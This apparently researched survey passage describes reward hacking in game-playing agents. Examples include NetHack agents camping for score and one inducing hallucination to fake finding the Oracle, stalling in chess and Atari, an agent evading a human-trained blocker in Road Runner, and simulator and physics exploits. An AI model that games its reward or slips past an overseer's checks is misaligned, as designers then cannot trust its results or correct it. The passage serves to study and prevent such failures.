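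New monsters keep appearing on every level of NetHack, so the score has no upper limit. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) says that many agents trained to maximise score therefore stay on the easy upper levels and kill whatever arrives, and that a perfect score-maximiser would never finish the game. Skilled human players often kill as few monsters as they can, because a more experienced character meets stronger enemies.

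The choice of measure affects human designers too, as a 2021 competition shows. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that they ranked entries by number of ascensions and then by median score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median decided the result. Ranking by median rewarded teams for improving their worst games, usually those with weak characters such as tourists and healers.

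Some entries deliberately kept their characters on the top levels, where weak characters are safer. This probably contributed to a high rate of starvation, since players who don't explore run out of food quickly. Others ended a game early once it had reached a certain score, to leave more time for the remaining games.

Dharna and colleagues are only partly right to describe the camping in this competition as something the agents learned. The top three entries were programs with hand-written strategies, and the best entry with a neural network also relied heavily on hand-written rules. In those cases, the programmers may have chosen to camp after seeing how the organisers would score entries.

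Training on score can also make an agent rush instead of camp. In a 2023 experiment (also discussed below, in the case of the hallucinated Oracle), an agent trained only on score hurried down the stairs before it was strong enough to survive, collecting gold and the rewards for reaching new levels. The same score can encourage either mistake, depending on how well the agent fights and which reward it finds first.

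The score is still a reasonable rough measure of how well humans play. Hambro and colleagues calculate that winning human games average 6.98 million points, while the best entry in the competition had a median of 5,300. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score possible.

### Counting new tiles

The ICLR post proposes replacing score with a measure called scout, which rises each time the player sees a new tile of the dungeon. Like the targets that give a reward only once, each tile counts only the first time, so killing another monster on a familiar level earns nothing. The dungeon has a finite number of tiles, so the total reward is also finite. The post argues that if the designer adds a fixed bonus for ascending, the agent with the highest reward will be one that wins.

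The BALROG benchmark already had a measure that is harder to inflate. It uses a character's experience level and depth to estimate a human player's chance of winning from the same position. According to the post, this is useful for final scoring but too sparse for training, since the number rarely changes.

The evidence for scout is thin. The post reports that an agent trained on it reached significantly deeper levels and did not linger near the start, but describes this as a qualitative observation. It also reports a modest improvement in scout after several changes to how agents see menus and use items. That experiment used scout to measure the effect of the interface changes, so it does not establish that scout is a better reward than score.

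A reckless agent would also head for deeper levels. Each new level has a whole map of unseen tiles, many of them visible from the stairs, so the agent could earn a lot of reward by descending as fast as possible and dying soon after. Fighting and finding food would add to its reward only indirectly, by keeping it alive to see more. An agent that survived better might make the opposite mistake and search every dead end before moving on.

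The reward also nearly stops on the journey back, when the game is hardest to finish, because the agent has already largely seen the levels it climbs through after taking the amulet. The bonus for ascending could make up for this, but it would come very late. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, a reward 10,000 steps in the future counts for about 0.00005 of its value, and the climb may take much longer than that.

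Counting tiles avoids a problem with Peter Whidden's *Pokémon Red* agent, which earned rewards for new screen images by watching animated water. According to Dharna and colleagues, Whidden stopped this by requiring a bigger difference before an image counted as new. A tile count needs no such threshold, as long as it records tiles by location rather than appearance.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

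In *NetHack*, appearances can also change because the player's character is hallucinating. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent achieved an unprecedented success rate while staying on the first level. It hunted a monster called a yellow mold, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate, which gave other monsters random appearances. When a monster beside the agent looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success.

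In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tested a reward learned from a language model's judgements. Meta's Llama 2 compared pairs of messages that appear during play, such as "The door opens.", and chose the one that suggested better progress. The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices, as Christiano and colleagues had done with human choices. To discourage the agent from triggering one message over and over, they divided each message's reward by Nᵝ, where N is the number of times it had appeared in that episode. If β were 2, the second appearance would bring a quarter of the first reward and the third a ninth, and even endless repetition would bring a total of only about 1.64 times the first reward.

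The agent also received 50 points for finding the Oracle. Its route to those points was far from simple:

1. It survived for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appeared.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse before doing anything else.
3. It approached another monster without attacking, even if the monster attacked first.
4. It stayed alive until the monster happened to look like the Oracle, before the hallucination wore off.

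The success rate was about 30% in the original paper, though Dharna and colleagues give 40%. An agent trained only on the 50 points never found the trick. With only the language model's reward, the agent played sensibly, killing more monsters and surviving longer. Klissarov and colleagues call the exploit "misalignment by composition" because it came from combining two rewards that cause no trouble separately. The agent learned to survive and fight from the language model's reward, and those skills let it find a rare loophole. The limit on repeated messages did not help because the loophole was in the 50-point reward.

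An obvious fix is to count a success only if the agent is not hallucinating. When Klissarov and colleagues tried this, the agent still performed well but succeeded less often. The loophole was therefore easier than the real task, but the agent could also learn to succeed without it. They also reworded the instructions to the language model, keeping nearly the same meaning, and the resulting agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. Designers can hardly rely on rewording, because nothing in the instructions showed beforehand which version was safe.

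### Gran Turismo Sophy's reward

An agent that has to win a car race under human rules can cheat in many more ways than an agent steering a boat in a lagoon. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony AI agent for the realistic racing game *Gran Turismo Sport*. The researchers adjusted its reward, a weighted sum of separate terms, by hand.

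| Term | How it is calculated | Shortcut it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, with no reward while off the track | Gaining distance across the grass |
| Leaving the track | Penalty: time off the track × speed² | Cutting a corner to arrive sooner |
| Wall contact | Penalty: time touching the wall × speed² | Using the wall to get round a bend |
| Tyre slip | Penalty for tyres sliding sideways | None; it helps the agent learn control |
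| Passing | Metres gained on nearby cars, minus metres lost | Following a fast car without trying to pass |
| Any collision | Fixed penalty, whoever is to blame | Pushing other cars off the road |
| Rear-end collision | Penalty that grows with the square of the difference in velocity | Ramming the car in front |
| Unsporting collision | Extra fixed penalty, used on one track | Careless contact that a general penalty did not prevent |

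The progress term gives the agent feedback ten times a second, whereas a reward for lap time would come only once a lap. The agent receives no progress reward while the car is off the track, so it earns nothing for the metres it skips. But a car that cuts a corner still reaches the next straight sooner and can collect more progress there. The penalty for leaving the track is meant to outweigh that gain. It is proportional to the square of the speed, so a cut at 200 km/h is penalised four times as heavily as an equally long one at 100 km/h.

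This penalty made the agent faster and kept it within the track limits more often. In time trials on the Maggiore track, agents trained with the penalty averaged 114.47 seconds a lap and stayed within the limits on 98% of laps, compared with 115.07 seconds and 90% for agents trained without it. The agents without the penalty may have found corner cuts that looked attractive early in training but led to slower laps overall.

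Squaring the speed produced very large penalties that made the agent's estimates of future reward unstable, so Wurman and colleagues limited the size of each learning update. On the Sarthe track, where cars exceed 300 km/h, they multiplied by speed instead of its square, but doubled the penalty at two tight sequences of bends that were especially easy to cut.

They say only that the wall penalty helps the agent learn to avoid walls. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sports Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an online summary of an earlier agent for the game, gives a more specific reason. Bouncing off a wall can be an easy way to get round a corner, so that agent's designers made the penalty grow with the car's kinetic energy.

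When rewarded for progress alone, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent at a safe distance instead of racing it, which earned progress without risking a crash. Wurman and colleagues added a reward for gaining ground on any car between 20 metres behind and 40 metres ahead. They subtracted any ground lost, which encouraged the agent to defend its position and kept it from earning extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and catching up. At Sarthe, they turned this reward off in the two sequences of bends, where the agent could otherwise earn it by cutting the corner to pass an opponent.

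Collisions were the hardest part to specify. Human stewards consider context when they decide who deserves a penalty in a race. The game's data showed when cars touched but not who was at fault. Wurman and colleagues tried several rules for assigning blame, but as the rules became more detailed, stewards and test drivers found the agents much too aggressive. This is probably because any precise rule for blame also defines which collisions go unpenalized, and an agent can learn to cause those collisions.

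The designers settled on penalising every collision, regardless of fault, with extra penalties for the worst kinds. When they raised the general penalty to reduce crashes at Sarthe, the agent became very timid, so they added a penalty for unsporting collisions instead. This applies when the agent hits a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or when it collides with a car in a bend, unless the opponent ran into it from behind in that bend. When they removed parts of the collision penalties in a later test, the agent again became too aggressive for the stewards and test drivers.

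With the same reward, agents learned to drive differently depending on their training opponents. Those that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, and those that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. Agents that trained against copies of themselves were unprepared for people, who may brake a fraction of a second earlier. A car following closely then hits them and receives a penalty. Wurman and colleagues trained their agent against a mixture of older agents and built-in drivers.

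The designers also did not rely on the reward to choose the final agent. Training produced thousands of versions, which they filtered by lap time, collisions and tests of particular skills. A committee then reviewed the results and videos, and test drivers raced against the candidates. For the crowded start at Sarthe, no single version was satisfactory, so they used one that started acceptably and switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

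In July 2021, four copies of the agent lost a team event to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. In October they won the rematch by 104 to 52. Between the two events, Wurman and colleagues enlarged the network, improved the training and the opponents, and adjusted the reward, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed to the win. The adjusted reward did not eliminate the shortcuts. In the October race at Sarthe, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact and the human team received one. Drivers on both sides also received smaller penalties for leaving the track, mostly in the final sequence of bends, where the designers had doubled the reward's penalty for leaving the track.

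## Stalling against an opponent

Stalling in a single-player game mostly wastes the designer's time, but in a two-player game it can also deny the opponent a win. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a draw or an unfinished game 0. A player with a 30% chance of winning and a 70% chance of losing has an expected score of −0.4 from playing on. Keeping the game from ending raises that player's expected score to 0 and lowers the opponent's from 0.4 to 0. Chess and Go had rules against stalling long before programs learned the games. Designers of self-play programs, which learn by playing against themselves, adopted those rules and added their own limits.

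### Draws, clocks and bans in human games

A losing chess player can delay defeat by not moving, so in competitive chess each player has a clock that runs only during that player's turn. Under the International Chess Federation's laws (FIDE, 2022), a player who runs out of time loses only if the opponent could give checkmate by some series of legal moves.

The clock does not stop a player who moves promptly but makes no progress. In perpetual check, for example, a losing player attacks the enemy king on every turn, so the opponent must keep responding and never gets to use their extra pieces. doc.surf's *threefold repetition* explains that the laws of chess no longer mention perpetual check, because other rules or an agreement between the players will end the game in a draw.

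One of those rules, threefold repetition, lets a player claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time with the same player to move and the same moves available. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. If nobody claims, the game ends automatically when the position occurs for the fifth time or after each side has made 75 such moves.

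The fifty-move rule in chess works like a stuck timer that resets after each capture or pawn move. The bonus in *Bank Heist* reset the timer endlessly, but the resets in chess run out because captured pieces never return and pawns never move backwards. The 16 pawns can make at most 96 moves, and there are at most 30 captures. For the opposing pawns to get past each other, at least eight of the pawn moves must also be captures, which leaves at most 118 resets. Two cooperating players could therefore make a game last about 5,900 moves each.

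In Go, two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. All common rule sets forbid an immediate recapture that restores the previous position. The Tromp–Taylor rules, a precise version that suits computers, forbid any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. A player who wants to continue the cycle has to play somewhere else first. The Tromp–Taylor ban guarantees that the game ends, but the game could still be very long because there are about 10¹⁷² ways to arrange stones on the board.

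### Length limits in AlphaZero's training

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It began with random moves and learned only from the results of its games, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

AlphaZero's chess games ended automatically in a draw at the third repetition of a position or after 50 moves without progress, and its shogi games at the fourth repetition. The neural network received the repetition count in both games and the no-progress count in chess, so it could learn to avoid an approaching draw.

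In one published game against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero moved a rook back and forth while Stockfish did the same with a bishop. On move 26, moving the rook back again would have produced the same position for the third time. AlphaZero pushed a pawn instead and won 61 moves later.

The draw rules still permit very long games, and AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. Silver and colleagues therefore also set a maximum game length, based on how long games typically last. DeepMind's pseudocode for AlphaZero sets the limit at 512 moves for chess and shogi and 722 for Go (twice the number of points on the board), counting each player's moves separately.

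A chess or shogi game that reached the length limit counted as a draw. A Go game has a winner and a loser, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues point out in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), so the program scored the board under the Tromp–Taylor rules. Each side received a point for every stone it had on the board and every empty point that only its own stones enclosed.

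A losing player could therefore gain from reaching the limit in chess but not usually in Go, where the player behind on the board still lost. But the Tromp–Taylor rules count a doomed stone as alive until someone captures it, so a player who is ahead has to capture such stones before the game ends. Some later attacks on Go programs exploited this rule.

The chess and shogi networks also received the total number of moves played, so AlphaZero could learn that a winning position on move 500 was probably worth only a draw. That is correct if the move limit is one of the game's rules, but human chess has no such limit. As with the time limits in Atari games, the designers could instead have treated the cut-off as a truncation and used the network's estimate of the final position as the result. This would have removed the reward for holding out until the cut-off, but early in training the estimates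 would have been little better than guesses.

### Why a winning program may shuffle

A program that is winning can also delay, although it has nothing to gain. If only the result counts, a win in 150 moves is worth as much as a win in five. Suppose a program estimates the value of a move that forces checkmate at 0.998 and the value of an aimless king move at 0.999. The program moves the king, even though the difference is only an error in its estimates, and it may face the same choice on the next turn. Near the fifty-move limit, further aimless moves start to look like draws, and the program finally makes progress.

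Users of Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaZero's method for chess, called this shuffling "trolling". Besides wasting time, it can throw away a win. In the forum thread *Endgame analysis*, one user complained that Leela could do this when it had many ways to win. A Leela Chess Zero blog post about Leela's 52.5 to 47.5 match win over Stockfish also reports that the program sometimes let the opponent escape from a lost position by perpetual check.

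A discount factor would make quick wins worth more, but it could also encourage gambling. With γ = 0.99 per move, a certain win in 60 moves is worth 0.55. A gamble that wins in five moves 60% of the time, and otherwise draws, is worth 0.57. The program would take the gamble and draw 40% of the games it could have won.

### Leela's estimate of moves left

Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a more limited remedy, an extra neural network output called the moves left head. It predicts how much longer the game will last, and the program can use this prediction to choose between moves of nearly equal value. The developers hoped this would reduce shuffling in matches. They also planned to use it in training games, so that the network might learn to avoid shuffling even without that help.

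Leela Chess Zero gives each move an evaluation between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. According to its *Engine parameters*, the program adds a bonus to moves that should shorten the game when it is winning. By default, the bonus is at most 0.03 and applies only when the evaluation is above 0.80 or below −0.80.

Suppose the bonus for a much shorter game is 0.025. A useful pawn move with an evaluation of 0.95 then scores 0.975 and beats an aimless king move at 0.96. A risky attack with an evaluation of 0.90 scores 0.925, so the program rejects it even though it would end the game just as quickly. The small cap on the bonus prevents the risky play that a discount factor can cause.

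The bonus discourages delay when the program is winning. When the program is losing, the bonus goes to moves that should make the game longer, which gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) recommends a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 for some experiments with contempt, a setting that makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker. This is probably because contempt raises the evaluation, so the bonus might otherwise start before the position is really won.

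Leela's search also treats a position's second occurrence as a draw by default, instead of waiting for the third. The winning side then has no incentive to return to an earlier position. This discourages loops, but not aimless moves that keep producing new positions.

There is little evidence on how well the moves left head works. In Smith's mailing-list thread *KataGo* (2021), one participant wrote that the project lacked the metrics and experiments to tell whether the head had helped. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length* (2021), Brian Richardson thought it reduced trolling but did not appear to make the program stronger. These are users' impressions, and neither thread includes a count of wasted moves.

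Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's endgame moves with tables of perfect play for positions with three or four pieces, a method that could not detect shuffling. With a strong network and 400 simulations per move, Leela made no mistakes with three pieces, and 714 in about 20.6 million positions with four.

Haque and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it changed the result under perfect play, for example from a win to a draw. A program with a king and queen against a lone king could therefore shuffle its king without making a mistake, but it would never give checkmate. The researchers leave for future work how often Leela keeps a win but moves further from checkmate, and whether it would run into the fifty-move rule.

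Another remedy for aimless play, used by the Go program KataGo, is to score a large win higher than a narrow one, so that good moves still raise the score when victory is certain. Smith suggested that a chess program could similarly score a win higher if it finishes with more material. Another participant objected that extra territory never hurts a Go player's chances of winning, whereas a chess player can have more material and still lose. A bonus for material could also cause more delay, because a winning program might promote every pawn to a queen before giving checkmate.

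### Serve clocks in two-player Atari games

A weak single-player agent can avoid losing points in Atari *Tennis* by refusing to serve. In the two-player version, this also stops the opponent from winning points. When Black, Terry and Santos (2020) adapted the Atari software for several agents in *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, they added a penalty for stalling. A player who stalled for several hundred frames in *Tennis*, *Double Dunk*, *Othello* or *Video Checkers* lost the game, along with the associated reward.

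When an agent is losing badly, a forfeit may lose it fewer points than it expects to lose by playing on. In that case, the agent does best to stall until the game ends in a forfeit.

The current software instead penalises each delay and lets the game continue. In the Farama Foundation's *Tennis*, a player who does not serve within three seconds receives a reward of −1 and the timer restarts, so an agent that never serves receives a total of −100 in five minutes. The limit in the Foundation's *Pong* is two seconds.

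The Farama Foundation's *Double Dunk* has a similar rule for choosing a play, with a limit of two seconds (120 frames). To choose one, the agent must hold the same action for a few steps and then press nothing. An untrained agent may not manage this in time, so the rule probably also penalises agents that aren't stalling.

All three pages mention that the penalty means the game is no longer purely zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the two players' rewards always add up to zero. The table shows the rewards in *Tennis*:

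| Outcome | Server | Receiver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server wins the point | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Receiver wins the point | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Server lets the clock run out | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Some training methods, such as AlphaZero, depend on the players' rewards adding up to zero. AlphaZero estimates one value for each position and flips its sign to get the opponent's value. This saves work in chess but can give the wrong value in *Tennis*.

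Suppose the receiver wins 60% of rallies, so serving is worth an average of −0.2 to the server and 0.2 to the receiver. If a training method records only the receiver's rewards and reverses the sign for the server, it scores letting the clock run out as 0 for the server. Stalling then scores higher than serving, and the penalty has no effect. If the method records only the server's rewards, it credits the receiver with a point whenever the server runs out of time. The server still learns to serve, but the receiver's estimates are too high.

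A designer can avoid both errors by recording each player's rewards separately, or by giving the receiver +1 whenever the server runs out of time. Chess takes the second approach, since a player who loses on time scores 0 and the opponent normally scores 1.

Once both players reliably serve on time, the penalty never applies and the game is zero-sum in practice, so the problem mainly affects early training. Black and colleagues had more serious trouble in *Joust* and *Wizard of Wor*, where agents trained by self-play did significantly worse than random play. They suggest the mixed incentives may have made both players too cautious. But players in those games also score points by destroying computer-controlled enemies, so the incentives are much further from zero-sum than in *Tennis*.

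A serve clock also doesn't make an agent play well after the serve. Black and colleagues trained a *Tennis* agent that moved to the best spot for receiving a basic serve and stayed there. They call this strategy simple but effective, though they tested the agent only against an opponent that moved at random.

### Whom each remedy favours

| Remedy | Who benefits | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
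| Forced draw, as in chess | The player who is losing | Perpetual check, or a pawn move just before the fifty-move limit |
| Length limit, scored as a draw | The player who is losing, if they can hold out | Any moves that keep the game going until the limit |
| Length limit, scored on the board | The player who is ahead | The leader can play safe until the limit |
| Penalty for the staller | The opponent | Waiting until just before the penalty applies |

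A forced draw ends the game but can reward the player who caused the delay. If draws are declared on repetition, a losing player who can force one gets 0 instead of −1. A length limit that ends in a draw gives the losing player the same benefit, but they have to survive longer to get it.

A penalty removes that reward but still allows some unpenalized delay. Suppose a *Tennis* agent loses every rally two seconds after serving. If it serves at once, it loses a point about every two seconds. Waiting almost three seconds before each serve avoids the penalty and stretches this to about five seconds per point. With a discount factor or a limit on episode length, losing more slowly is better for the agent.

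A designer also has to know whom to penalise. In *Tennis* only one player can serve, so that player is clearly to blame for a delay. When a chess position repeats, both players have moved back and forth, and either may have had a good reason, so a draw avoids having to decide who is at fault. Shogi tournaments penalise a player only when the blame is clear. A fourth repetition normally cancels the game and the players start again, but if one player caused it by giving check on every move, that player loses.

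## Physics exploits and human vetoes in simulated worlds

A serve clock works because software can measure a delay. Other unwanted behaviour is easier to recognise than to define, so a designer may instead have a person watch the game and block bad moves. Researchers tested this on three Atari games in 2017 and trained a neural network to take over from the person. Faults in a simulated world are harder to guard against, because agents often find them before designers think of them.

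### Blocking moves before they happen

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn a game without ever making a forbidden move. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this, because the agent learns to avoid a mistake only by making it. In their scheme, a person sees each action before it reaches the game and replaces any forbidden action with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.

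Nothing in an Atari game does real harm, so the researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each:

| Game | Forbidden outcome | What replaces a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up |
| *Space Invaders* | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | The same action without firing |
| *Road Runner* | The player loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chooses again |

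A person can prevent all three at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in *Pong* would have been a poor choice of event to prevent, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. They then paused the game and trained a neural network, called the blocker, to imitate their decisions about which actions to forbid. The blocker estimates how likely each action is to be forbidden and stops the action if that likelihood is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to let no forbidden action through, even if that meant blocking some harmless ones. The blocker then screened the agent's actions during 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

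The overseers also had to collect examples from the whole game. In *Space Invaders* the agent starts on the left, and after the overseers blocked it a few times, it stayed to the left of the first barrier, where it received no penalties. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours to see it shoot at the other barriers, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 forbidden outcomes in each game, while those with oversight caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, oversight cut deaths on Level 1 from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

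### Why the blocker had to stay

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalized for forbidden moves but not blocked from making them. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could earn in an episode, so a forbidden move was never worthwhile. These agents made far fewer forbidden moves than agents without oversight, but they never stopped entirely.

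In *Pong*, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no penalties, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned from earlier ones. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 30%.

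The researchers confirmed this by switching off learning in a trained agent. While still learning, the agent attempted about 12 forbidden moves per 1,000 episodes, and the blocker stopped them all. With learning off, it attempted three per 1,000, and none once it also stopped choosing actions at random. A designer could therefore remove the blocker, but only after training ends.

Relying on penalties also lowers an agent's returns early in training. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier study that shares two authors with *Trial without Error*, set a speed limit for the paddle in *Catcher*, a simplified *Pong*. After 400,000 actions, an agent that only received penalties played almost as well as one that could not break the limit, but its total return over all of training was about five times worse.

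### Dying for points in Road Runner

In *Road Runner*, the player is a bird that collects seed while a coyote chases it. If the bird dies at the right moment on Level 1, it repeats part of the level. An agent that hasn't mastered Level 2 earns more points this way than by advancing, so it learns to let the bird die on Level 1.

An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of this exploit. But after 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The bird looks different in that position, which is probably why the blocker missed the danger.

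The blocker had made dying harder, but the agent received a penalty only when the blocker intervened, so a death that the blocker missed still earned the extra points. Random exploration eventually produced such a death, and training reinforced it.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker. The retrained blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, to the one death per 10,000 frames reported above. Labelling mistakes explain much of the failure, but the blocker still missed some deaths. A designer who knew about the exploit could also have removed the incentive by not counting points from the repeated part of the level.

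### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time by multiplying three numbers: the time needed to judge one observation, the number of observations for each forbidden attempt, and the number of attempts the blocker needs as examples. For *Pong* this gives

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

The total is small because an untrained agent attempts forbidden moves all the time. After 200,000 frames, the *Pong* agent made only about one attempt per 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that made so few attempts from the start would take about 110 days of continuous watching. A cautious agent makes the person harder to replace, and the researchers suggest using agents that seek out forbidden moves early on.

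The agent also has to reach every kind of danger while the overseer is watching. If the forbidden outcome in *Montezuma's Revenge* were walking off a ledge, the agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges, and the overseer would have to watch for at least a year.

In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that if new situations arise late in training, the person must either watch throughout or be called back by a system that detects those situations. He adds that in a simulation, a designer can let the bad action happen and respond afterwards. Blocking it can still save time if the action would end the episode early or leave the agent stuck.

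### Vetoes by looking ahead

Software can also veto moves without copying a person. Before each move, the program in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari emulator to explore what could happen over the next few steps. It then plays the agent's highest-rated action among those that cannot lead to a forbidden state within those steps.

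This method requires people to write definitions instead of watching for hours. The researchers wrote 43 safety properties by hand, such as not losing a life, and call their choice "highly subjective". They tested five kinds of trained agent. All five violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for every agent. In *Assault*, for example, every agent let its gun overheat, which costs a life, even though holding fire at the last moment would have prevented it.

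Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix every violation the researchers considered simple. But it can't prevent a complete miss in *Bowling*, because the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it passes the pins.

Later systems look further ahead by using a learned model of the game instead of the emulator. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends an earlier method, which predicts 15 steps ahead, with learned estimates of the danger beyond that point. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) adds a second policy, trained only to avoid danger, which takes over when the program predicts a violation. Such a veto depends on the learned model's accuracy, and agents can exploit its errors.

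### A learned copy of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's imitation of a scene from the shooting game *Doom*. The network had learned to imitate the scene by training on 10,000 games of random play. In the real scene, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent scores one point for each step it survives, up to 2,100.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a simulated game, but it found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. They had given the agent access to the internal state of the network simulating the game, which made such weaknesses easier to find. Dharna and colleagues cite the case as an example of an agent exploiting a weak environment.

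A neural network has no faulty line of code to correct, so the researchers made the imitation less predictable. The network predicts a range of possible next moments, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly it picks one. At a higher temperature, a trick that needs an exact response from the network works less often. The table gives average survival times, compared with 210 steps for random play in the real game.

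| Temperature | Steps survived in the imitation | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn from. At the highest, the imitation was so erratic that the agent learned less. The best setting was in between, but Ha and Schmidhuber could find it only by testing agents in the real game, because choosing by scores in the imitation would have led to one of the two worst settings.

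For harder tasks, they recommend alternating between the simulated game and the real one. The agent would collect new experience in the real game, and the network would learn from it about the situations the agent now reaches.

### StarCraft units without reflexes

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) was designed to give each *StarCraft II* soldier its own learning agent, which sees only what is near that soldier. But the agents left their control zone, so the game's built-in player took over. This broke a rule that the software did not enforce. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going to plan. The team noticed that the agents were leaving the zone only when they looked at what the agents were doing.

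Samvelyan and colleagues also limited how much the game helps the agents. An idle unit in *StarCraft II* normally fires back when an enemy attacks it. The researchers replaced the agents' units with copies that never respond by themselves, so a unit fights only when its agent orders it to. They left the enemy's units unchanged. Agents can also attack only enemies within shooting range, which stops a built-in command from walking a unit to a distant enemy and attacking it.

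These repairs don't depend on what the agent learns, because they remove the help. They also make the units behave differently than in the ordinary game, but this matters little here because the researchers did not intend the benchmark as training for full *StarCraft II*.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. On each step, hiders receive +1 if no seeker sees any of them and −1 otherwise. Seekers receive the opposite. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and neither team earns anything for hiding or seeking. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but they are not directly rewarded for doing so.

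The teams developed new strategies in response to each other. The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* and the others from Baker and colleagues:

| Episodes played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
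| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to the shelters |
| 458 million | Hiders lock every box before they build |

The researchers thought the fourth stage would be the last. In the fifth, which they call box surfing, a seeker climbs a locked ramp, steps onto a box and grabs it. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulation lets them do this even when they aren't touching the ground, so the seeker pushes itself along and the box moves with it.

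Baker and colleagues left box surfing in the game. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it but found it "exciting". The paper presents it as one of six stages of progress, but also lists it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid. The hiders learned to prevent it by locking every box, though teams of one or two often ran out of time.

### Penalties at the edge of the play area

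The designers discouraged hiders from fleeing the play area behind a wall or box. In the final game, agents receive a reward of −10 if they go too far outside the play area, beyond an 18-metre square. Packt Hub, a technology site, says that hiders rarely learned to flee this way even without a penalty.

If the penalty applies on every step outside, a hidden runaway receives −9 per step, which is much worse than the −1 for being seen. A single 10-point penalty would be too weak because a runaway would recover it in five steps by staying hidden, which earns 2 points more per step than being seen.

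Other exploits relied on how the simulation handles contact between objects. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at the right angle to send them through the wall, where seekers could no longer use them. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Baker and colleagues don't describe fixing the physics to prevent either exploit. In a simpler version of the game, they did penalise agents for taking objects outside, which would also discourage pushing ramps through the wall.

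A boundary penalty can also slow learning. In a variant of the game where hiders had to protect food from seekers, the researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. They added a penalty of −1 for hiders that came too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. The hiders instead used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Without the penalty, the hiders found the same strategy in half the training time.

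### What the designer must know beforehand

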